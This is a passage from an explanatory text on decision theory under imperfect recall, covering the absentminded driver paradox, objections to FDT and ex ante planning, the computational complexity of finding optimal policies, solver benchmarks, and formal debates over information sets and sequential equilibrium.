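The objection is stronger when the agent knows something the planner would not have known. The philosopher William MacAskill described such a case in 2019. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The right box is empty and costs $100 to take. The left box is free, but a predictor has put a bomb in it if it expected the agent to take the right box. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases. The agent can see a bomb in the left box. A policy of taking the left box even then almost always avoids both the bomb and the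 $100 fee, because the predictor would nearly always have foreseen the choice and left the bomb out. FDT and UDT therefore recommend taking the left box despite the visible bomb.

It is hard to see why someone looking at the bomb should care that this policy does well in other cases. A supporter can answer that people with this policy nearly always keep their $100 and almost never see a bomb. That is a good reason to adopt the policy beforehand, but a supporter who offers it to someone who never had that chance is assuming that success in other cases matters to that person, which the critic denies.

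Wolfgang Schwarz argues against functional decision theory (FDT) in *On Functional Decision Theory*. In one of his examples, a man is certain that having children would make him miserable. His father faced the same choice and followed FDT, so if following FDT meant not having children, the man would probably not exist. He would rather be miserable than not exist, so under FDT he should have children. But he already exists, and nothing he does now could change that.

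A hypothetical plan also has to be made from a particular standpoint. In counterfactual mugging, someone planning before the coin toss would choose to pay, while someone planning after it would refuse. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that a causal planner's best policy in Newcomb's problem can depend on when the plan is made, because a commitment helps only if it comes before whatever the predictor bases its forecast on. An agent that actually planned did so at a definite time. For other agents, the standpoint is the root of the decision tree, and the person drawing the tree chooses where to put the root.

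The objection is weakest for artificial agents, because their designers did have a planning stage. Tewolde and colleagues argued in 2024 that AI agents and teams should judge their choices by ex ante utility, while people may care more about their current selves. Suppose an agent should go right at the start for a payoff of 2, but its policy goes left with a small probability ε. After left, one action yields 1 and the other 0. An agent that has already gone left gains 1 by choosing the better action, but a designer evaluating the policy before play expects a gain of only ε.

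If ε is 0, the designer gains nothing from the better action at that node, so an ex ante optimal policy may prescribe the worse one. An agent that unexpectedly reached such a node would need some other reason to choose well. The designer's standpoint is also of little help to copies that care only about themselves, since they do not share the designer's goal.

### How hard it is to find the best policy

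The driver can find the best policy with a little algebra, but this is not possible in most large trees. Every polynomial is the expected utility of some tree, so finding the best policy is as hard as maximising polynomials in general.

Computer scientists measure a problem's difficulty by how running time grows with the problem's size. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a short proof of a "yes" can be checked quickly, and an NP-hard problem is at least as difficult as every problem in NP. Deciding whether some policy in a tree reaches a given expected utility is NP-hard. Approximation does not make the problem easy. Tewolde and colleagues note that, even when all payoffs lie between 0 and 1, it is NP-hard to tell trees in which some policy reaches a target from trees in which every policy misses it by some fixed amount below 1/8.

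The exact question may be harder still. Gimbert and colleagues show that with absentmindedness it is as hard as any question in the existential theory of the reals, a class of questions that ask whether any real numbers satisfy a given set of polynomial equations and inequalities. The exact problem may lie outside NP partly because the best probabilities can be irrational, so nobody can write them out in full as a proof. Without absentmindedness, some best policy is always pure, and the problem is only NP-complete, meaning it is NP-hard and also belongs to NP.

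### Settling for a first-order optimum

An algorithm can improve a policy in small steps rather than search for the best policy overall. It stops at a first-order optimum, a policy from which no small shift in probability raises expected utility at a positive rate. This is also called a Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) point. The driver's only first-order optimum is the best policy, c = 2/3.

Tewolde and colleagues proved in 2023 that the first-order optima of a tree are exactly its (CDT, GT) equilibria. An algorithm that improves the whole policy in small steps therefore stops only where a causal thirder, considering one node at a time, would have no reason to deviate, even though the algorithm doesn't calculate any self-locating probabilities.

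Finding an approximate (CDT, GT) equilibrium is hard for the class CLS (continuous local search), meaning that it is at least as hard as any problem in the class. CLS contains search problems that always have a solution because gradual improvement must eventually stop. Nobody knows a fast method for CLS-complete problems, the hardest in the class, when a solution must be accurate to many digits. The hardness result holds even for trees with a single information set, no chance nodes and at most five moves on any path. It also holds for trees without absentmindedness, so the difficulty does not come from forgetting one's place.

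To prove that the problem also belongs to CLS, Tewolde and colleagues assumed that one can easily calculate a minimum for how often the agent visits each information set it reaches at all. For the driver, who always reaches an exit, the minimum is 1. The assumption matters because the value of an action at a node involves dividing by the expected number of visits, so when visits are extremely rare, a tiny error in ex ante utility can become a large one. In 2024 Tewolde and colleagues avoided this division by measuring deviations in ex ante utility.

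The table gives the difficulty for one-player trees. High precision means the permitted error can be exponentially small in the size of the problem. Low precision means the running time may grow as a power of 1/error.

| What to find | High precision | Low precision |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a policy reaches a target value | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| An (EDT, GDH) equilibrium, with a fixed limit on actions per information set | PLS-complete | fast |
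| A (CDT, GT) equilibrium | CLS-complete | fast |

PLS is a class of search problems about step-by-step improvement among separate options, and it includes all of CLS. Without the limit on actions, finding an (EDT, GDH) equilibrium is probably slow even at low precision. Checking one is also harder than checking a causal equilibrium, where testing each pure action is enough. An evidential agent may be able to gain only by mixing actions, so one has to search all the mixtures.

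### Sixty-one problems

In 2026, Tewolde and colleagues tested these methods on 61 decision problems, ranging from 86 nodes to about 23 million. Some modelled tests of an AI agent in simulation, some were random trees, and the rest were based on privacy rules. In the privacy problems, an agent looks for hidden groups of suitable candidates, such as blood donors, and must forget everyone who turns out to be unsuitable. This resembles a game of Battleship in which the player remembers the hits but not the misses.

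The exact solver was Gurobi, a commercial program that stops when it has proved that no policy is better than the one it has found. The other methods look only for a first-order optimum. Gradient descent repeatedly moves the policy a short way in the direction that raises utility fastest. AMSGrad uses earlier slopes to adjust the size of its steps. Regret matching keeps a running total for each action, which grows when the action would have done better than the current policy and shrinks when it would have done worse. It chooses actions in proportion to their positive totals. A variant, regret matching plus, resets any negative total to zero.

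Each run lasted up to four hours, or twelve hours for the three largest privacy problems. The other methods started from 12 random policies, and the table uses their median results.

| Method | Problems on which it finished | Problems on which it found the best value, including ties |
|---|---|---|
| Gurobi (exact) | 27.9% | 36.1% |
| Gradient descent | 72.1% | 44.3% |
| AMSGrad | 98.4% | 60.7% |
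| Regret matching | 83.6% | 70.5% |
| Regret matching plus | 90.2% | 70.5% |

AMSGrad finished 60 of the 61 problems and regret matching plus finished 55. The comparison favours AMSGrad because Tewolde and colleagues tried 27 combinations of settings for it on each problem and reported the best, while regret matching has no settings to adjust. Regret matching plus also found the best value more often. For an agent that wants a good policy, this matters more than a proof that the algorithm has stopped improving.

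A method can also finish without finding the best policy. On one random tree with about 12,200 nodes, Gurobi took nearly two hours to find a policy worth 1.00. The other methods finished within seconds, but their policies were worth between 0.90 and 0.97. On a simulation problem with 540,000 nodes, Gurobi ran out of time with a policy worth 6.41, while regret matching found one worth 8.54 in about 20 seconds. Across the simulation problems, the fast methods' results agreed with one another and matched Gurobi's wherever it finished.

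### Getting stuck

These results are better than the theory guarantees. Tewolde and colleagues also constructed problems in which the fast methods do very badly. In one, the agent makes four choices in one information set and receives 16 for the sequence left, left, right, right. If it goes left with probability x, its expected utility is 16x²(1 − x)². The best policy is to toss a fair coin each time, which earns 1 on average. Regret matching takes such a large first step that it nearly always moves to always going left or always going right. Both policies earn 0, and changing a single choice would not help, so it stays there. Gradient descent finds the best policy if it starts close enough.

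In another example the utility is (x¹⁰ − 0.1)²/0.1, which is 0.1 at x = 0 and 8.1 at x = 1. The utility falls until x is about 0.79 and rises after that. All the fast methods move to x = 0 if they start below 0.79, so about four out of five random starts end with a utility of 0.1.

An agent can also get stuck without absentmindedness, like the person who keeps to "hide left, look left" although the key is worth 2 in the right drawer and only 1 in the left. Tewolde and colleagues use a game with the same payoffs and point out that raising the payoff of 2 can make the inferior equilibrium arbitrarily bad by comparison. A higher payoff also makes that equilibrium easier to avoid. With a payoff of 2, choosing right is better if the probability of choosing right at the other decision is above 1/3, whereas with a payoff of 1,000 that probability only has to be above 1/1,001.

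An agent that intends to follow the best policy may end up with a much worse one because it cannot search all the alternatives. Starting the search from many different policies helps but does not guarantee finding the best one.

### Several players

With several players there may be no stable set of policies to find. The forgetful footballer was one example, and Lambert and colleagues give another in which a policeman is chasing the driver. The policeman waits either at the first exit or at the end of the highway. A camera at the second exit catches anyone who leaves there. The driver gets 1 for escaping and 0 otherwise, and the policeman loses whatever the driver gains. If she continues with probability p and he waits at the first exit with probability q, she escapes with probability

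p²q + (1 − p)(1 − q).

For any fixed q, this curve bends upward, so she does best at one end, by always exiting or always continuing. But if the policeman knows which she will do, he will wait in the right place and catch her. So no pair of policies is a Nash equilibrium. An equilibrium would exist if the driver could toss a coin once at the start and remember the result, but the game rules out that kind of memory.

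A multiselves equilibrium still exists, because it considers changes to the driver's action at only one exit at a time. In this equilibrium, she continues with probability 0.618 and the policeman waits at the first exit with probability 0.447. She escapes 38% of the time, but would escape 55% of the time if she changed her whole policy to always exiting while his stayed the same. Equilibria of this causal kind always exist, but evidential ones may not. The driver has only one information set, so an evidential deviation changes her whole policy, and the game has no evidential equilibrium for the same reason that it has no Nash equilibrium.

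The driver's 38% is also the highest chance of escape that she can guarantee herself against a policeman who knows her policy. If she knows his policy instead, the lowest chance he can hold her to is 50%. Tewolde and colleagues show that when one player's gain is the other's loss, a Nash equilibrium exists exactly when these two figures are equal. Deciding whether a game has a Nash equilibrium, even an approximate one, is probably harder than any problem in NP, because one must check each candidate set of policies against every possible deviation.

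## Objections to the game-tree model

As noted earlier, a single-player game tree cannot represent copies with separate payoffs, its policies assume a fresh random draw at every node, and its ex ante standard may mean little to an agent that never had a chance to plan. Some theorists also rule out information sets that contain two nodes on one path, and others doubt that information sets describe what an agent knows.

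### Theories that forbid a second visit

Some formal theories of games exclude absentmindedness. *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness* does so through a property called "No Absent-mindedness", which means that no information set contains two different nodes on the same path. *The Category of Node-and-Choice Forms* (2019) describes this property as a standard assumption that is widely regarded as very weak. Piccione and Rubinstein pointed out that, unlike some authors, they did not assume it.

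In economists Carlos Alós-Ferrer and Klaus Ritzberger's theory, the rule follows from the definition of a choice. Rapsch (2024) extends their theory in *Decision making in stochastic extensive form II* and proposes the name "Heraclitus property", which recalls the philosopher's remark that nobody steps into the same river twice.

In this theory, a node is the set of outcomes still possible there, and a choice is the set of outcomes it leaves open. At the first exit, the driver may still end up in the disastrous area, at home or at the motel. Continuing leaves home and the motel. At the second exit, these are the only outcomes left, so the same choice would rule out nothing. *On the Foundations of Dynamic Games and Probability* (Rapsch, 2025) describes decision making as an active reduction of uncertainty, and a choice that rules out nothing does not count as available. Two nodes can share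 an information set only if the same choices are available at both, so the two exits cannot share one. The same holds for any two nodes on a path, because the choice that leads to the later node leaves open everything possible there and so would rule out nothing.

Rapsch does not deny that people forget, but he suggests that the driver's paradox comes from the model of absentmindedness rather than from absentmindedness itself. His own model is Gilboa's two-agent version, in which each agent can use a private random number to randomise. Chance decides which agent comes first, so each agent's information set has two nodes, but they lie on different paths. Rapsch proves that this model has perfect recall.

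The algebra shows what this description loses. If the two agents continue with probabilities c₁ and c₂, the expected payoff is

2c₁ + 2c₂ − 3c₁c₂.

When both probabilities equal c, this is the driver's expected payoff, 4c − 3c². But the product of the two agents' probabilities has replaced c², so the agents can earn 2 by acting differently, as Piccione and Rubinstein objected. The theorist therefore has to add a separate requirement that both agents follow the same rule. For a forgetful driver or copies of a program, that requirement is part of the situation, and a shared information set expresses it directly.

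*Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2021) also keeps the single rule, but uses an influence diagram, which shows decisions and chance events as a network instead of a tree. One decision node fixes the driver's rule, and a chance node for each exit represents what the rule produces there. The expected payoff is again 4c − 3c². But because the exits are now chance nodes, the diagram cannot represent a driver who stops at one and wonders whether to change course.

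Both descriptions change the original game, not just its notation. *The Category of Node-and-Choice Extensive-Form Games* (2020) shows that if two games differ only in how they label nodes and choices, either both have absentmindedness or neither does. Rapsch has good reason for his ban, because he wants a theory that covers continuous time, where a strategy can fail to determine an outcome. That reason does not apply to a finite tree like the driver's, where every policy gives every path a definite probability.

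### What the agent knows about its own policy

Halpern argued in 1997 that an information set does not show whether an agent knows its own policy or can change it midway. Halpern and Pass (2022), in *Sequential Equilibrium in Games of Imperfect Recall*, use a tree from Piccione and Rubinstein to explain the problem. The tree involves forgetting but no absentmindedness. Nature goes left or right with equal probability, and the agent sees which. The agent can then stop or go on. If it goes on, it forgets nature's move and has to say "left" or "right".

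| Nature's move | Stop | Go on, say "left" | Go on, say "right" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2 | 3 | −6 |
| Right | 2 | −2 | 4 |

The best plan is to stop after left, and to go on and say "right" after right, for an average of 3. But once nature has gone left, the agent would rather go on and say "left", which pays 3 instead of 2. Whether this works depends on something the tree leaves out:

- If the agent will remember its new plan, it gets 3 after left and still gets 4 after right, for an average of 3.5.
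- If it will forget the new plan and follow the old one, it says "right" and gets −6 after left, for an average of −1.

Battigalli assumed the second kind of agent in his similar example. The first kind remembers which plan it is following, so it can tell apart two nodes in the same information set and say "left" at one and "right" at the other. It therefore earns more than any policy in the tree allows. *Characterizing Solution Concepts in Games Using Knowledge-Based Programs* cites Halpern's conclusion that nodes in the same information set may be quite different from situations that an agent cannot distinguish.

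An agent may also forget its plan. It could then work the plan out again, as Wei Dai suggested for the driver, but this can fail if two plans are equally good. Halpern and Pass change the payoffs after nature moves right to −6 for "left" and 3 for "right", so that the two halves of the tree mirror each other. The agent can now earn an average of 2.5 by gambling only after nature moves left or only after it moves right. If the agent goes on and forgets both nature's move and its plan, it has to guess, which earns −1.5 on average. A prudent agent might therefore always stop and take 2. A program can avoid the problem by breaking ties the same way every time.

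Li and Wang (2015), in *From rules to runs*, trace the ambiguity to two uses of information sets, which may represent either the information a game's rules give a player or what the player actually knows during play. These can differ even for players who forget nothing. The rules may give a card player the same information whether or not an opponent holds the three of spades, but a player who remembers that someone has already played that card knows the opponent cannot have it. Li and Wang propose specifying the rules separately from the player's ability to observe and reason, then using both to calculate what the player knows at each point. Halpern and Pass similarly suggest that a tree for bridge should show only the uncertainty that a player with perfect memory would have. They would describe what the player keeps track of separately, as part of the player's algorithm.

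Adding the change of mind to the tree can also answer Halpern's objection. Halpern and Pass add a small chance ε that the driver reconsiders at an exit, at most once per trip. If the driver remembers the new policy, the exits from that point on form a second information set. As ε shrinks, the best policy approaches exiting with probability 1/3 at ordinary exits and 2/3 after reconsidering. Piccione and Rubinstein's calculation at the exit also recommended 2/3, which is correct in this tree because the driver reconsiders rarely and is equally likely to do so at each exit they reach, so three fifths of these occasions are at the first exit. The two answers to the driver's problem therefore belong to different trees. If the driver changes only the present action and then forgets the change, any later exit belongs to the original information set again, and the result is the modified multiself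 approach.

### A revised sequential equilibrium

Uncertainty about what an agent can change also affects sequential equilibrium, a standard test of rational play that David Kreps and Robert Wilson defined in 1982. It requires each player's policy to be the best available from every information set onwards, including sets that play never reaches. In the game where nature chooses left or right, no policy passes this test. Halpern and Pass revise the test for players who commit to a policy at the start and remember it.

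Halpern and Pass first redefine the driver's belief about each exit as the probability of reaching it, given that the driver reaches the information set at all, rather than the probability of being there now. Under the best policy, these probabilities are 1 for the first exit and 2/3 for the second. They add up to more than 1 because the driver can reach both exits on the same trip. To evaluate a change of policy, Halpern and Pass start from the set's upper frontier, which consists of the nodes that no other node in the set precedes. For the driver this is only the first exit, so the calculation is the same as in the bar, and no change improves on the best policy.

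They also restrict which changes an agent may consider. An agent that reconsiders at one information set can change its behaviour only there and at sets that lie wholly after it. In the example, the final choice between "left" and "right" can follow either of nature's moves, so it does not lie wholly after the move to the left. An agent that reconsiders after that move can therefore change only whether it stops. If it went on, it would say "right" and get −6, so it has no reason to depart from the best plan.

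However, a worse plan also passes, in which the agent goes on after left, stops after right and says "left". It is worth 2.5, and no change after left alone or after right alone improves it. Halpern and Pass therefore let the agent consider changes at several information sets at once. Every node of the final choice follows either left or right, so an agent who considers the two together can compare complete plans, and only the plan worth 3 passes.

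Halpern and Pass prove that every finite game has a sequential equilibrium in this revised sense, and that each one is also a Nash equilibrium. With perfect recall, the new definition selects the same policies as the old one. Halpern and Pass let players choose a policy at random before the game and remember the choice, so the forgetful footballer can toss a coin once and kick to the side she planned. Her earlier game did not allow this memory, so its lack of a Nash equilibrium does not contradict their result.

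Hillas and Kvasov gave a similar definition in 2020, but the two definitions can disagree when a path visits an information set twice. Halpern and Pass give an example in which an agent can play L and receive 2 immediately, or play R and face a second decision, where it can stop for 1 or go on and return to the first information set. This time L gives 0 and R gives 1.5. The best policy is to play L at once. If an agent with this policy somehow reaches the second decision, Halpern and Pass say it should treat its R as a slip and expect to play L next, so it should stop for 1. Hillas and Kvasov say it should take the R as a sign of how it will act, so it should go on and expect 1.5. CDT and EDT disagree in much the same way about deliberate deviations, and the tree does not settle either dispute.

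### States that depend on the act

Piccione and Rubinstein remark that being at the second exit is not a state in Savage's sense, because it depends on the driver's own act. This raises a more basic problem, since the expected utilities of different acts have a common basis only if the states have the same probabilities whichever act the agent is considering.

As a result, the instruction to maximise expected utility at the exit is ambiguous. It gives Piccione and Rubinstein's 1/3 if the probabilities of being at each exit stay fixed as the policy varies, and the evidential thirder's 0.53 if they change with it.

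The two matched pairs of belief rule and decision theory lead to different answers to the objection. A causal thirder keeps the exits as states but considers only what to do on the present visit. That choice cannot affect where the driver already is, so the probabilities of the exits are the same for both actions. However, these probabilities still come from the policy that the driver is assumed to follow. The method can therefore test a given policy, but a driver who has no policy yet has no beliefs from which to derive one.

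An evidential double halver compares whole policies, so the states must be something that no policy affects. Suppose that a random number between 0 and 1 is waiting at each exit, and the driver continues if the number is below c. The pair of numbers is a proper state in Savage's sense. With c = 2/3, the cases are:

| First number | Second number | Probability | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| above 2/3 | any | 1/3 | 0 |
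| below 2/3 | above 2/3 | 2/9 | 4 |
| below 2/3 | below 2/3 | 4/9 | 1 |

The average is 4/3, the same as in the bar. The numbers and the policy together now determine whether the driver reaches the second exit, so the calculation does not need a separate probability for being there.

The objection therefore succeeds against Piccione and Rubinstein's calculation at the exit and against EDT with thirding, because both evaluate a policy for every visit while treating the current exit as a state. It doesn't succeed against either matched pair.

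### Ignorance that forms no partition

The game-tree model cannot represent a driver who would recognise the first exit but cannot tell, at the second, which exit it is. In one version that Piccione and Rubinstein mention, this driver thinks at the second exit that there is a 10% chance it is the first.

One defence of the model is that this driver is reasoning badly. A driver who knows they would recognise the first exit can infer that an exit they don't recognise is the second. But Piccione and Rubinstein wanted imperfect recall to cover failures of inference as well as memory, so under this defence the model would explain less than they hoped.

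An ordinary tree can include a similar driver for whom the 10% is justified. Suppose the driver recognises the first exit nine times out of ten and never recognises the second. A chance node determines whether the driver recognises the first exit, and a recognised first exit forms its own information set. With the usual payoffs, the driver should continue after recognising the first exit and leave the highway at any exit they don't recognise. This gets the driver home on 90% of trips, for an average payoff of 3.6. On every trip the driver reaches exactly one exit without recognising it, and that exit is the first on 10% of trips, so thirders and halvers both assign a 10% probability to an unrecognised exit being the first.

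For a driver who always recognises the first exit, the same 10% is a mistake, and a tree with ordinary information sets cannot represent it. With the usual payoffs the mistake is harmless, because leaving at the second exit still looks better than continuing. But if the disastrous area had a payoff of −30 instead of 0, leaving would seem to be worth 0.1 × (−30) + 0.9 × 4 = 0.6, and continuing would seem to be worth at least 1. The driver would go on to the motel, although leaving was a safe way home. Results that assume a partition can also fail for such a driver, as Board's counterexample to the multiself theorem showed.
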